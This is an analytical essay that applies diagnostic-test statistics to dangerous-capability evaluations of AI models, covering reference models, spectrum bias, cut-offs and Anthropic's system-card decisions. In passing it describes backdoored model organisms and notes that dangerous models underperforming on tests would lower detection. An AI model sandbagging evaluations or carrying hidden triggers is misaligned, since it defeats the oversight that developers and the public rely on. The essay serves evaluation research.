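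*A Feasibility Study to Increase Chronic Hepatitis C Virus RNA Testing* covers people using homeless services in Amsterdam. Few infections were expected, so the priors were based on earlier research and expert opinion. The paper lists each prior odds ratio next to the result because readers can't interpret the result without it. Developers with three known positives should also publish their priors next to their results.

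### Why more harmless models barely help

Harmless models are easier to find than dangerous ones, so a developer might try to improve its estimate by testing many more harmless models. The next table keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, assumes that the test flags every dangerous model, and adds 0.5 to each cell.

| Dangerous models | Harmless models | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
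|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1% to 25% | 91 | 3.0 to 2,700 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 127 | 6.2 to 2,600 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4% to 6% | 132 | 6.8 to 2,600 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.1% to 25% | 793 | 31 to 20,000 |

With 2,000 harmless models we know the false-positive rate well, but the upper limit of the odds ratio is still about 380 times the lower one. As with test A's single miss, the smallest cell contributes most of the standard error. In the first row, the empty cell for misses contributes 2 of the total of 3.0 under the square root, and the three hits contribute 0.29. Testing more harmless models could reduce only the remaining 0.7. *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables* (2012) also warns that one cell probability near zero can make the interval "of little use".

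Adding 27 dangerous models improves the estimate much more than adding 1,980 harmless ones. It raises the interval's lower limit from 3 to 31 and the lower limit on sensitivity from 37% to 90%. The interval is still wide because there are still no misses.

### Adding dangerous models on purpose

Medical researchers studying a rare disease often use a case-control design, in which they recruit people with the disease and people without it separately instead of testing the whole population. A developer could likewise select known dangerous and non-dangerous models separately. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a random sample of 23 has a 79% chance of containing no dangerous models, but the developer can deliberately include three.

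Sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the odds ratio don't depend on the base rate, but the predictive values do. In our example, 3 of the 4 flagged models are dangerous, or 75%. With 200 harmless models, it would be 3 of 13, or 23%. Both figures depend on how many models of each kind the testers chose to include.

*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (Al Labadi, Evans and Liang, 2021) shows that, in a Bayesian analysis, researchers can learn about the base rate from the number of sick people they find only if they sample from the whole population. If they sample sick and healthy people separately, their predictive values have to rely on their prior for the base rate. Testing more reference models would make a developer more certain of the test's error rates, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about the base rate.

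With so few positives, the likelihood ratios are also very uncertain. The observed rates of 100% and 5% give a ratio of 20 for a flag, but combining the lower limit on sensitivity, 37%, with the upper limit on the false-positive rate, 25%, gives only about 1.5. For a clearance, the observed rates give a ratio of zero, which would mean that a cleared model can't be dangerous. The pessimistic limits give 0.84, which would lower a 1% probability of danger to 0.84%. Combining two limits this way is more cautious than using a 95% limit on the ratio itself, but with only three positives, a developer can't rule out the pessimistic figure when arguing that a cleared model is safe.

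### Reference models as positive controls

Laboratories routinely run a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect. A reference model known to have a dangerous capability could do the same job. If the test misses it, the developer learns at once that the test can miss such models. If the test flags it, that is much weaker evidence about the test, as the 37% limit shows. Kaur's measure of discrimination also requires a success rate against a model like this.

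AI researchers already build models with known faults and call them model organisms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, compares them to mice that medical researchers have given a disease. In one example, researchers gave models a hidden "backdoor" that made a specific trigger cause harmful behaviour, then checked whether safety methods could find it. The agenda adds that outsiders could build such models to audit the methods a company uses internally.

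A control has to resemble the models it represents. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should reliably show the intended behaviour and stay about as capable as the model it came from. If the extra training damages its general ability, we can no longer learn much from it about capable, unaltered models. Researchers have not always checked for such damage. According to the paper's comparison, Marks and colleagues' 2025 work on hidden objectives reported how often the behaviour appeared but not whether the model had kept its knowledge or its ability to hold a conversation.

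These examples concern how a model behaves, and it is harder to build a control for what a model can do. A company that trained a model to help make biological weapons, to check that its test works, would create the danger it was trying to prevent. It could train a model in a similarly difficult but harmless skill, but it would then have to show that the test detects both skills equally well. Or it could use an existing model that it already treats as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has designated as Critical in cybersecurity, would be an obvious choice for cybersecurity tests.

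Strong reference models seem particularly valuable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which isn't about dangerous capabilities, uses a small set of reference models to predict how well new models perform. Removing the strongest references made the predictions much worse, while removing the weakest did less damage. The paper suggests that strong references matter most when the new model is better than most of the set. Frontier models usually are, so a developer's old controls may soon be of little use for assessing its newest model.

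A developer might try to get 29 positives by making 29 versions of one reference model, but the test results for these versions would probably be highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.5 = 15, so the 29 versions would count as about two independent positives.

### Known positives may be too easy to detect

The known positives probably don't resemble the dangerous models that developers will use the test on, though we have assumed so far that they do. The models we can confidently label as dangerous tend to be far above the capability threshold, while developers most need the test for models close to it, where the answer isn't obvious.

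Suppose a test's score equals a model's true ability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the cut-off is at the capability threshold. The table shows how the test would perform on models at different distances from that threshold.

| Distance from the threshold | Flagged if above it | Flagged if below it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 10 points | 84% | 16% | 28 |
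| 5 points | 69% | 31% | 5 |

If three reference models were each 20 points above the threshold, the test would have a 93% chance of flagging all of them. It would still miss almost a third of the dangerous models only 5 points above the threshold.

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, now called spectrum bias, in medicine in 1978. They argued that a test can look more accurate than it is if a study doesn't include a broad enough range of sick and healthy patients. Their two examples, a blood test for cancer and one for bacterial infection, had both seemed promising until later results were disappointing. According to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, recruiting sick and healthy patients separately makes spectrum bias more likely, because researchers who start with people whose condition they already know tend to select clear-cut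 cases. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman therefore tell emergency doctors to check how a study chose its patients.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes two hypothetical studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The second tests the general population, 10% of whom are infected, and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With 10% infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. The odds ratio falls from about 1,000 to 30. A negative result divides the odds of infection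 by about 32 in the first study but only by about 3 in the second, and this difference in negative results would matter more to a developer looking for evidence of safety.

Real tests also show the effect. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* reviews studies of police officers trained to recognise people who have taken drugs. In one laboratory study, the officers were less accurate with people given a low dose than with people given a high dose of the same drug, for every drug tested at different doses. The study had highlighted its results for doses three and six times the usual prescription. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of magnetic resonance scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. (A factor that large is only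 possible on a scale such as the odds ratio.)

How researchers choose their cases sometimes makes little difference to a test's measured accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled several studies, then left out four that had recruited people nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave similar results, with a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.99 and an odds ratio of 280. But the interval for that odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130, so the check could have missed a moderate effect of case selection. It also dealt only with healthy people who were too easy to clear, so it doesn't address a developer's main worry, which is that the dangerous models used to test accuracy are too easy to catch.

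Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because the accuracy measured in clear-cut cases may be correct for those cases and misleads only when people apply it to others. No calculation in this section corrects for that. If all 29 reference models are far above the threshold, the lower limit of 90% applies only to such models. Sensitivity also falls if dangerous models perform below their ability when tested, and reference models that perform at full strength would not reveal this.

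Developers could deal with part of the problem by varying the strength of their controls, as the drug study varied the dose. They could test versions of a model saved at different stages of training and report how often the test flags each one. Someone would still have to judge which version first crossed the capability threshold, but readers could see how quickly the detection rate falls as the models get weaker.

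## Choosing the cut-off score

Even if a developer knew how often its test flags models at each level of capability, it would still have to decide which score counts as a yes. The best cut-off depends on how rare dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### The rule for the best cut-off

Suppose a model with a certain score has probability p of being dangerous. If we clear it, our expected loss is p times the cost of a miss. If we flag it, our expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore better when

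p/(1 − p) > cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of danger given the score. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before the test, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule:

flag if likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

A score's likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at that score, so the best cut-off is where the slope falls to the value on the right.

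At a base rate of 1%, the odds against a model being dangerous are 99 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, we should flag a model only if its score is more than 99 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 0.99. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the ratio falls to 0.099, so we should flag a model even if its score is ten times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones.

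### Youden's index

Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a measure that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts and that medical researchers call Youden's index. Lowering the cut-off to include another score raises sensitivity by the fraction of dangerous models with that score, and raises the false-positive rate by the fraction of harmless models with it. The index therefore rises whenever the first fraction is larger than the second, which means the score's likelihood ratio is above 1.

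A required ratio of 1 is right only if the harm of a miss, divided by the harm of a false alarm, equals the odds against danger. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10% it would have to be nine times as bad, and at 50% equally bad.

In the example of twelve models, the index is 0.625 at cut-offs of both 67 and 48, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose the same rates hold in a population where 1% of models are dangerous, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. If a miss counts as a loss of 99, both cut-offs have an expected loss of 0.37. If a miss counts as 1,000, the expected loss rises to 2.62 at the higher cut-off but stays at 0.37 at the lower one, which misses no dangerous models. If a miss counts as only 10, the higher cut-off is better, with an expected loss of 0.15, and a cut-off of 81 is better still, at 0.05.

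### When a test is worth using

A test helps with a decision only if acting on its verdicts does better than ignoring them. Without a test, a developer can flag every model or flag none. The expected loss per model with a test is

π × (1 − s) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × f × cost of a false alarm

where s is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The table gives this loss at a base rate of 1%, with a false alarm costing 1.

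| Cost of a miss | Flag none | Test B | Test A | Test C | Flag every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 0.99 |

When a miss counts as a loss of 100, test A reduces the expected loss from 0.99, the lowest possible without a test, to 0.20. The difference of 0.79 is the test's value for this decision. Tests B and C are worth about 0.48 each. Their values are equal because they have the same Youden's index and the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm is very close to 99.

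When a miss costs 1,000, only test C is worth using, although it carries the fewest bits of the three at this base rate.

Each test is useful only over a limited range of costs. If a miss is too cheap, even a flag isn't strong enough evidence to justify acting, so we should clear every model. If a miss is too costly, even a clearance isn't reassuring enough, so we should flag every model. We find the two limits by dividing 99 by each of the test's likelihood ratios:

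| Test | Clear every model if a miss costs less than | Flag every model if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 890 |
| B | 2.4 | 196 |
| C | 50 | 4,060 |

In each row, the upper limit is 81 times the lower one. This ratio equals the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one, which is the odds ratio. The odds ratio therefore shows how wide a range of costs a test is useful for, but not where that range lies.

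The three tests could be one set of tasks with three cut-offs, since they lie on the same curve, along which the odds ratio is constant. The best cut-off would then depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Test B's cut-off is best when a miss is about 5 times as bad, test A's when it is 99 times as bad, and test C's when it is about 2,050 times as bad. When a miss is more than about 8,000 times as bad, no cut-off on the curve does better than flagging everything.

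### What the rule implies for precaution

A biological attack could kill a great many people, whereas an unnecessary safeguard mostly inconveniences users and costs the developer money. Many people would therefore say that a miss is far more than 4,060 times as bad as a false alarm. If so, at a base rate of 1%, the developer should protect every model without waiting for the results of our three tests. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a test can justify releasing a cleared model only if clearance divides the odds of danger by more than 1,000.

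If the prior probability that a small model is dangerous were one in 100,000, using test A to decide which small models to protect would be better than protecting them all, unless a miss was more than about 900,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds to a flagged model. Adding a filter on requests about viruses is much less disruptive than halting development, so it makes sense to add the filter on much weaker evidence. A single cut-off that triggers several responses at once will be too high for some of them or too low for others.

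### If the costs and base rates are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Koessler and colleagues had a similar reason for recommending that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities.

The rule depends only on the odds of danger before the test multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Kaur's formula for clean runs uses the same product. But the product can still be very uncertain. If the base rate is between 1% and 10%, and a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the product ranges from about 1 to 1,100. Test A is worth using only if the product is no higher than 9, and test C only if it is no higher than 41.

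A developer that doesn't state how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm still makes a guess about it when it acts on a test result. If it believes the base rate is 1% and releases models because test A cleared them, it is acting as if a miss were less than 890 times as bad as a false alarm. It could publish that break-even figure and let readers decide whether they agree.

Uncertainty about the test's accuracy also affects the choice. With three known positives, the pessimistic estimate was that a clearance multiplies the odds of danger by 0.84. At that value, flagging every model is better than relying on the test once a miss is about 118 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation is too rough to choose between cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.82, but it can show that a developer's cut-off makes sense only under assumptions few people would accept.

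### Cut-offs in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report of test results that accompanied the model, distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that the model is below a capability threshold, but a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. A rule-in test has a higher bar and should identify models that have crossed the threshold. Even then, the company's chief executive and another senior official make the decision after considering all the evidence.

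In our terms, a rule-out test should resemble test C and a rule-in test should resemble test B.

The main thresholds in question for Opus 4.6 were CBRN-4, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of a remote junior Anthropic researcher. The table lists some of the cut-offs, including a few for lower thresholds.

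| Test | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | None given with the test | 79% and 90% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Experts' average score | 48.3% |
| Experts writing a virus protocol with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | Further analysis and expert advice on real bottlenecks | 6.6 |
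| 45 hard software problems | More than half solved | A majority of tasks that take an engineer 2–8 hours | 21.2 solved |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | Estimated hours of expert work | 190 times (best run) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | An expert's solution | 34 times |
| Suite of AI research tasks | 0.6 | A cautious level for ruling out AI R&D-4 | 0.612 |

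Several cut-offs are based on human performance. These are easy to explain, but a model that matches an expert on a set of questions isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic can't apply the rule for the best cut-off because it would need to know how common each score is among dangerous and harmless models, and it has no reference standard for telling which models are dangerous.

The way testers calculate a score can have the same effect as moving the cut-off. For the two virus tasks, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. A model with a one-in-five chance of scoring above 80% on each attempt has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. On its automated biology tests, Anthropic also took the highest score from several versions of the model. Both choices make a miss less likely and a false alarm more likely.

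In the protocol trial, PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered this cut-off to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the problems people would meet in a laboratory.

According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. That result is positive under the old cut-off and negative under the new one. Anthropic had announced the change in an earlier model's card, so the change could not have been a response to this result. But the example shows how much a verdict can depend on a judgement about the cut-off.

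The trial also gave participants different amounts of time with each model. Those given two days with Claude Opus 4 averaged 8.4 critical failures, those given three days with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those given four days with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from the deadlines, so a fixed cut-off means little unless the conditions are also fixed.

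### Tests that nearly every new model passes

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates the models its users care about. Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, as were most of its automated tests for AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 also saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests. It solved about 100% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each.

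Two of the biology tests remained in use for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, with the same numerical cut-offs:

| Model | Virus task 1 (cut-off 0.80) | Virus task 2 (cut-off 0.80) | Virology questions (cut-off 0.221) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
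| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Fourteen of the 15 scores exceed the cut-off, and the other is 0.01 below it. If nearly every new model exceeds a cut-off, nearly all the harmless ones do too, so the false-positive rate is close to 1. Sensitivity can't be higher than 1, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is also close to 1. For example, a test that flagged every dangerous model and 95% of harmless ones would raise a 1% probability of danger to only 1.05%.

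A score below the cut-off would still be strong evidence of safety, but developers will rarely see one. If a new model did score low, they would probably suspect that something had gone wrong with the test.

Raising the cut-off helps only if the scores still separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The cut-off for the virology questions could be raised, because the best score in the table is 0.58. But nobody knows which higher score would indicate danger. On the first virus task, Sonnet 4.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5.1 is more capable overall, so a higher cut-off might flag the wrong model.

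A high score on a saturated test can also be inconclusive. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may be correct, but a test can't warn of a dangerous capability if evaluators treat its positive results as inconclusive.

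### Relying on surveys and expert opinion

When automated tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the decision depends on people's judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model had "just barely reached" the benchmark cut-offs for ruling out AI R&D-4. Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its employees, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

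Ryan Greenblatt criticized that card, arguing that such evidence can establish little. The survey's stated condition for a negative verdict was that more than half of employees thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and more than half thought it made them less than three times as productive. That condition would still have held if a quarter of the staff had said the model could do the job, even though that many positive answers from people who work with it every day would be substantial evidence of danger. The cut-off was therefore too high for a rule-out test, although the actual count of zero was reassuring.

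The same criticism applies to cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, most of the tests were saturated and the company gave no cut-off. In biology, the verdict depended mainly on a written trial with a result close to the threshold. Greenblatt still thought Opus 4.5 was very probably below the thresholds, but he relied partly on its similarity to earlier models and on outside evidence. He would have been much less sure from the card alone.

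The survey for Opus 4.6 had no cut-off set in advance. Of 16 employees, two said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher in their area, and three said it probably could with three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic then contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic, so the final count was zero.

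Anthropic describes following up only the positive answers, which can only turn a yes into a no. The clarifications may well have been right, but some of the 11 who said no could also have misunderstood the question. Following up only the positive answers reduces false alarms and can increase misses, which are the errors a rule-out test most needs to avoid.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

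In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, the threshold for developing new chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September.

To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic asked experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave a median of 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

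Another exercise gave a more worrying result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely overcame the gap in expertise, but judged that weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and hard-to-spot mistakes kept the model below CB-2.

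Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but considered the evidence weak. The decision relied heavily on subjective ratings from a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten. The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which models design RNA sequences and Anthropic compares their results with those of 57 skilled people. People could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. That many tokens cost about $50 at list prices. The reviewers estimated that the people had received between two and ten times the model's resources. If more computing would have raised the model's score, the test is less sensitive than it appears.

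The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence for this model, although it had given outsiders access to study other risks. They suggested letting a third party read the unpublished data and ask questions. The third party could then check whether Anthropic had interpreted its evidence fairly, but the number of experts would stay the same.

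### Anthropic's defence

In its announcement of a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results arrive.

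Anthropic adds safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on advanced biology as Mythos 5, despite placing both below CB-2. Anthropic also says it may spend less time discussing this question when the necessary protections are already in place.

This fits the calculation above. If a miss would be so harmful that the developer would protect the model whatever the test showed, the verdict has no value for that decision. But this defence applies only to the safeguards the company actually uses. A verdict below CB-2 still matters if a positive one would have led to a stronger measure, such as withholding the model. Anthropic also has to know that the safeguards work.

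### Two cut-offs and an undecided zone

One remedy is to add a middle range of scores that triggers further evaluation instead of a yes or a no. Anthropic's virus tasks already have such a range, between 50% and 80%.

To work out where such a zone should lie, suppose we assign a loss of 0.2 to a further investigation, 1 to a false alarm and 100 to a miss, and that the investigation always gives the right answer. Investigating is better than clearing a model if its probability of danger is above 0.2/100, or 0.2%. It is better than flagging the model if the probability that it is harmless is above 0.2/1, or 20%, which means that the probability of danger is below 80%. At a base rate of 1%, we should therefore investigate every model whose score has a likelihood ratio between about 0.2 and 396.

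A flag from any of our three tests falls inside this zone. When danger is rare, a positive result should usually lead to further investigation rather than a final verdict. If we investigate the flagged models, test C's expected loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and test A's falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Test C is then slightly better than test A, because the investigation removes test C's false alarms and test C misses very few dangerous models.

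Real investigations are slower and less reliable than this. A model can also stay in the middle zone indefinitely if the closer look is inconclusive, so the developer should say in advance how it will treat such a model. Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" for AI R&D-4 and responded by preparing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult judgements about the threshold.

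### Warning levels below the threshold

A related proposal is to keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 but add intermediate warning levels. One reason given is that showing a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which a developer can't safely test. The developer can conclude that the model hasn't crossed CB-2 by finding just one step where it seems weak, so even a developer acting in good faith will tend towards that conclusion.

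Intermediate levels would be set for particular bottlenecks. For example, a developer could commit to adding safeguards if a model cut the time experts needed for a task by a stated amount, or if experts had to correct it less often than a stated rate. Testers can measure both, and a developer that commits before seeing the results has less room to explain them away.

The decision rule supports triggering less burdensome responses on weaker evidence. Suppose the base rate is 1%, the full response carries a loss of 1, and a miss carries a loss of 100. The full response then requires a likelihood ratio of at least 0.99. A safeguard that carries a tenth of the full response's loss and prevents half of the harm requires a ratio of only about 0.2.

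Each new warning level needs its own cut-off, which someone has to justify. Google's alert thresholds work similarly, and their value depends on how much warning they give. Warning levels make the response to partial evidence more predictable without strengthening the evidence.

### Harder tests and fuller scores

Harder tests could restore some separation between models' scores. For AI research, these might be tasks that take a person a week or two. In July 2026, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated, that the company was relying on impressions, and that he saw no sign of a fix.

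New tests may soon become so easy that a pass is no evidence of danger. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview's average on an earlier sequence-design test was already above the 75th percentile of skilled human participants. A test can also be so hard that dangerous models fail it as often as harmless ones, in which case a failure is no evidence of safety. A developer therefore needs some reason to think that a dangerous model would pass. Without models known to be dangerous, that reason can only be an argument about which abilities the harm requires.

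Anthropic already publishes many full scores, which contain more information than a yes-or-no result. Readers can see that Opus 4.6 exceeded the cut-off for AI research tasks by only 0.012 and that Opus 4.5 had exceeded it by 0.004. They could choose their own cut-offs if they also knew each score's likelihood ratio.

Sometimes a developer can't justify any cut-off. Anthropic said it couldn't determine what score should count as a pass on a set of creative biology questions, although a very low score would suggest that a model couldn't help with creative weapons work. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the questions, and biologists with PhDs averaged 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic used the results only as a weak sign of progress between models, and warned that gradual improvement can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

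### From thresholds to overall risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the company's approach more broadly. *Section 2* describes the change as less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, and the company's announcement supports this. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, that assess overall risk from what models can do, how people might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps both the reports and the external review.

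In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still gives verdicts on the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds and uses numerical cut-offs, although it now calls exceeding a cut-off a sign of "notable" capability.

The new approach is closer to the decision rule, because a sensible choice depends on the probability of danger, the harm that would follow and the burden of preventing it, as well as the test score. A capability threshold leaves out most of these factors. But an overall assessment can make the reasoning harder to check. Readers can verify that 0.81 is above 0.80, but they can verify that a risk is "low" only if the company gives its estimates of these factors.

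In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on what the company says about itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

Anthropic still needs a cut-off under the new policy, because it has to decide whether to release each model and with which safeguards. At some level of overall risk, its decision would change. If Anthropic stated that level in advance, outsiders could compare it with the next Risk Report.

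## Successive models and several tests at once

Most of our calculations treat a new model as a random draw from a population in which a fixed share of models, often 1%, is dangerous. But developers release models in sequence, and each new flagship is usually more capable than the last. The probability that the newest model is dangerous may therefore stay close to 0 for years and be close to 1 soon after the first dangerous model appears.

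### A base rate that rises over time

Suppose the industry releases 147 models that have practically no chance of being dangerous, followed by three with chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. We would expect 1.5 dangerous models among the 150, a base rate of 1%. But 1% is the wrong prior for every one of them. The table extends our earlier results for test A to a prior of 90%:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a flag | After a clearance |
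|---|---|---|
| 1% (average of all 150 models) | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

If test A cleared the last model, a developer who used the average would estimate the chance of danger at about one in 900, when the actual chance would be one in two.

We can also learn about later models from the results for earlier ones. Suppose we test three models, each more capable than the one before, so if one is dangerous, every later one is too. Before testing, we think it equally likely that the dangerous capability first appears in the first model, the second, the third or none of them. The third model therefore has a 75% chance of being dangerous. Test A clears the first model, flags the second and clears the third.

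The third model's own clearance would lower its probability of danger from 75% to 25%. To use all three results, we calculate how likely they are in each of the four cases:

- All three models are dangerous: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009
- The second and third are dangerous: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081
- Only the third is dangerous: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- None is dangerous: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081

The third model is dangerous in the first three cases, so its probability of danger is 0.099/0.180, or 55%. This is more than double the figure we got from its clearance alone, because we now also count the flag on its predecessor.

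Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it based Claude Opus 5.5's CB-1 label on the labels of earlier models. The reasoning fails for a small, cheap model that is weaker than its predecessors. The evidence is also weaker than this reasoning implies if one flaw in the test affects all three results.

### How a maths exam can look like a danger test

Rising ability can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose testers pool their results for 80 early models, all harmless, and 20 late models, half of them dangerous. They use a maths exam as the test, and it flags 5% of the early models and 90% of the late ones. Among the late models, it flags dangerous and harmless ones at the same rate.

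| Models | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None exist | 4 of 80 | Undefined |
| Late | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| All | 9 of 10 | 13 of 90 | 53 |

In the pooled table, the exam has a sensitivity of 0.90, a false-positive rate of 0.14 and an odds ratio of 53. But it can't distinguish a dangerous late model from a harmless one. It only separates early models from late ones, which the testers could have done from their release dates. Any score that rises with general ability could produce the same result.

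To check for this, testers can compare models of similar general ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Testers could sort models into narrow bands on this scale and calculate the odds ratio within each band. If it stays well above 1, the test is measuring something besides general ability.

With so few known positives, most bands would contain one dangerous model or none. Matching can also remove real evidence, because general ability may be part of what makes a model dangerous. The maths exam is still a reasonable way to rule out very weak models, but it doesn't help with the newest ones, which are the models a developer has to decide about.

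### How closely danger scores follow general ability

Scores on ordinary benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It warns that the correlation depends on the range of release dates, because models from very different years will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Among models released close together, rankings may differ more from one benchmark to another.

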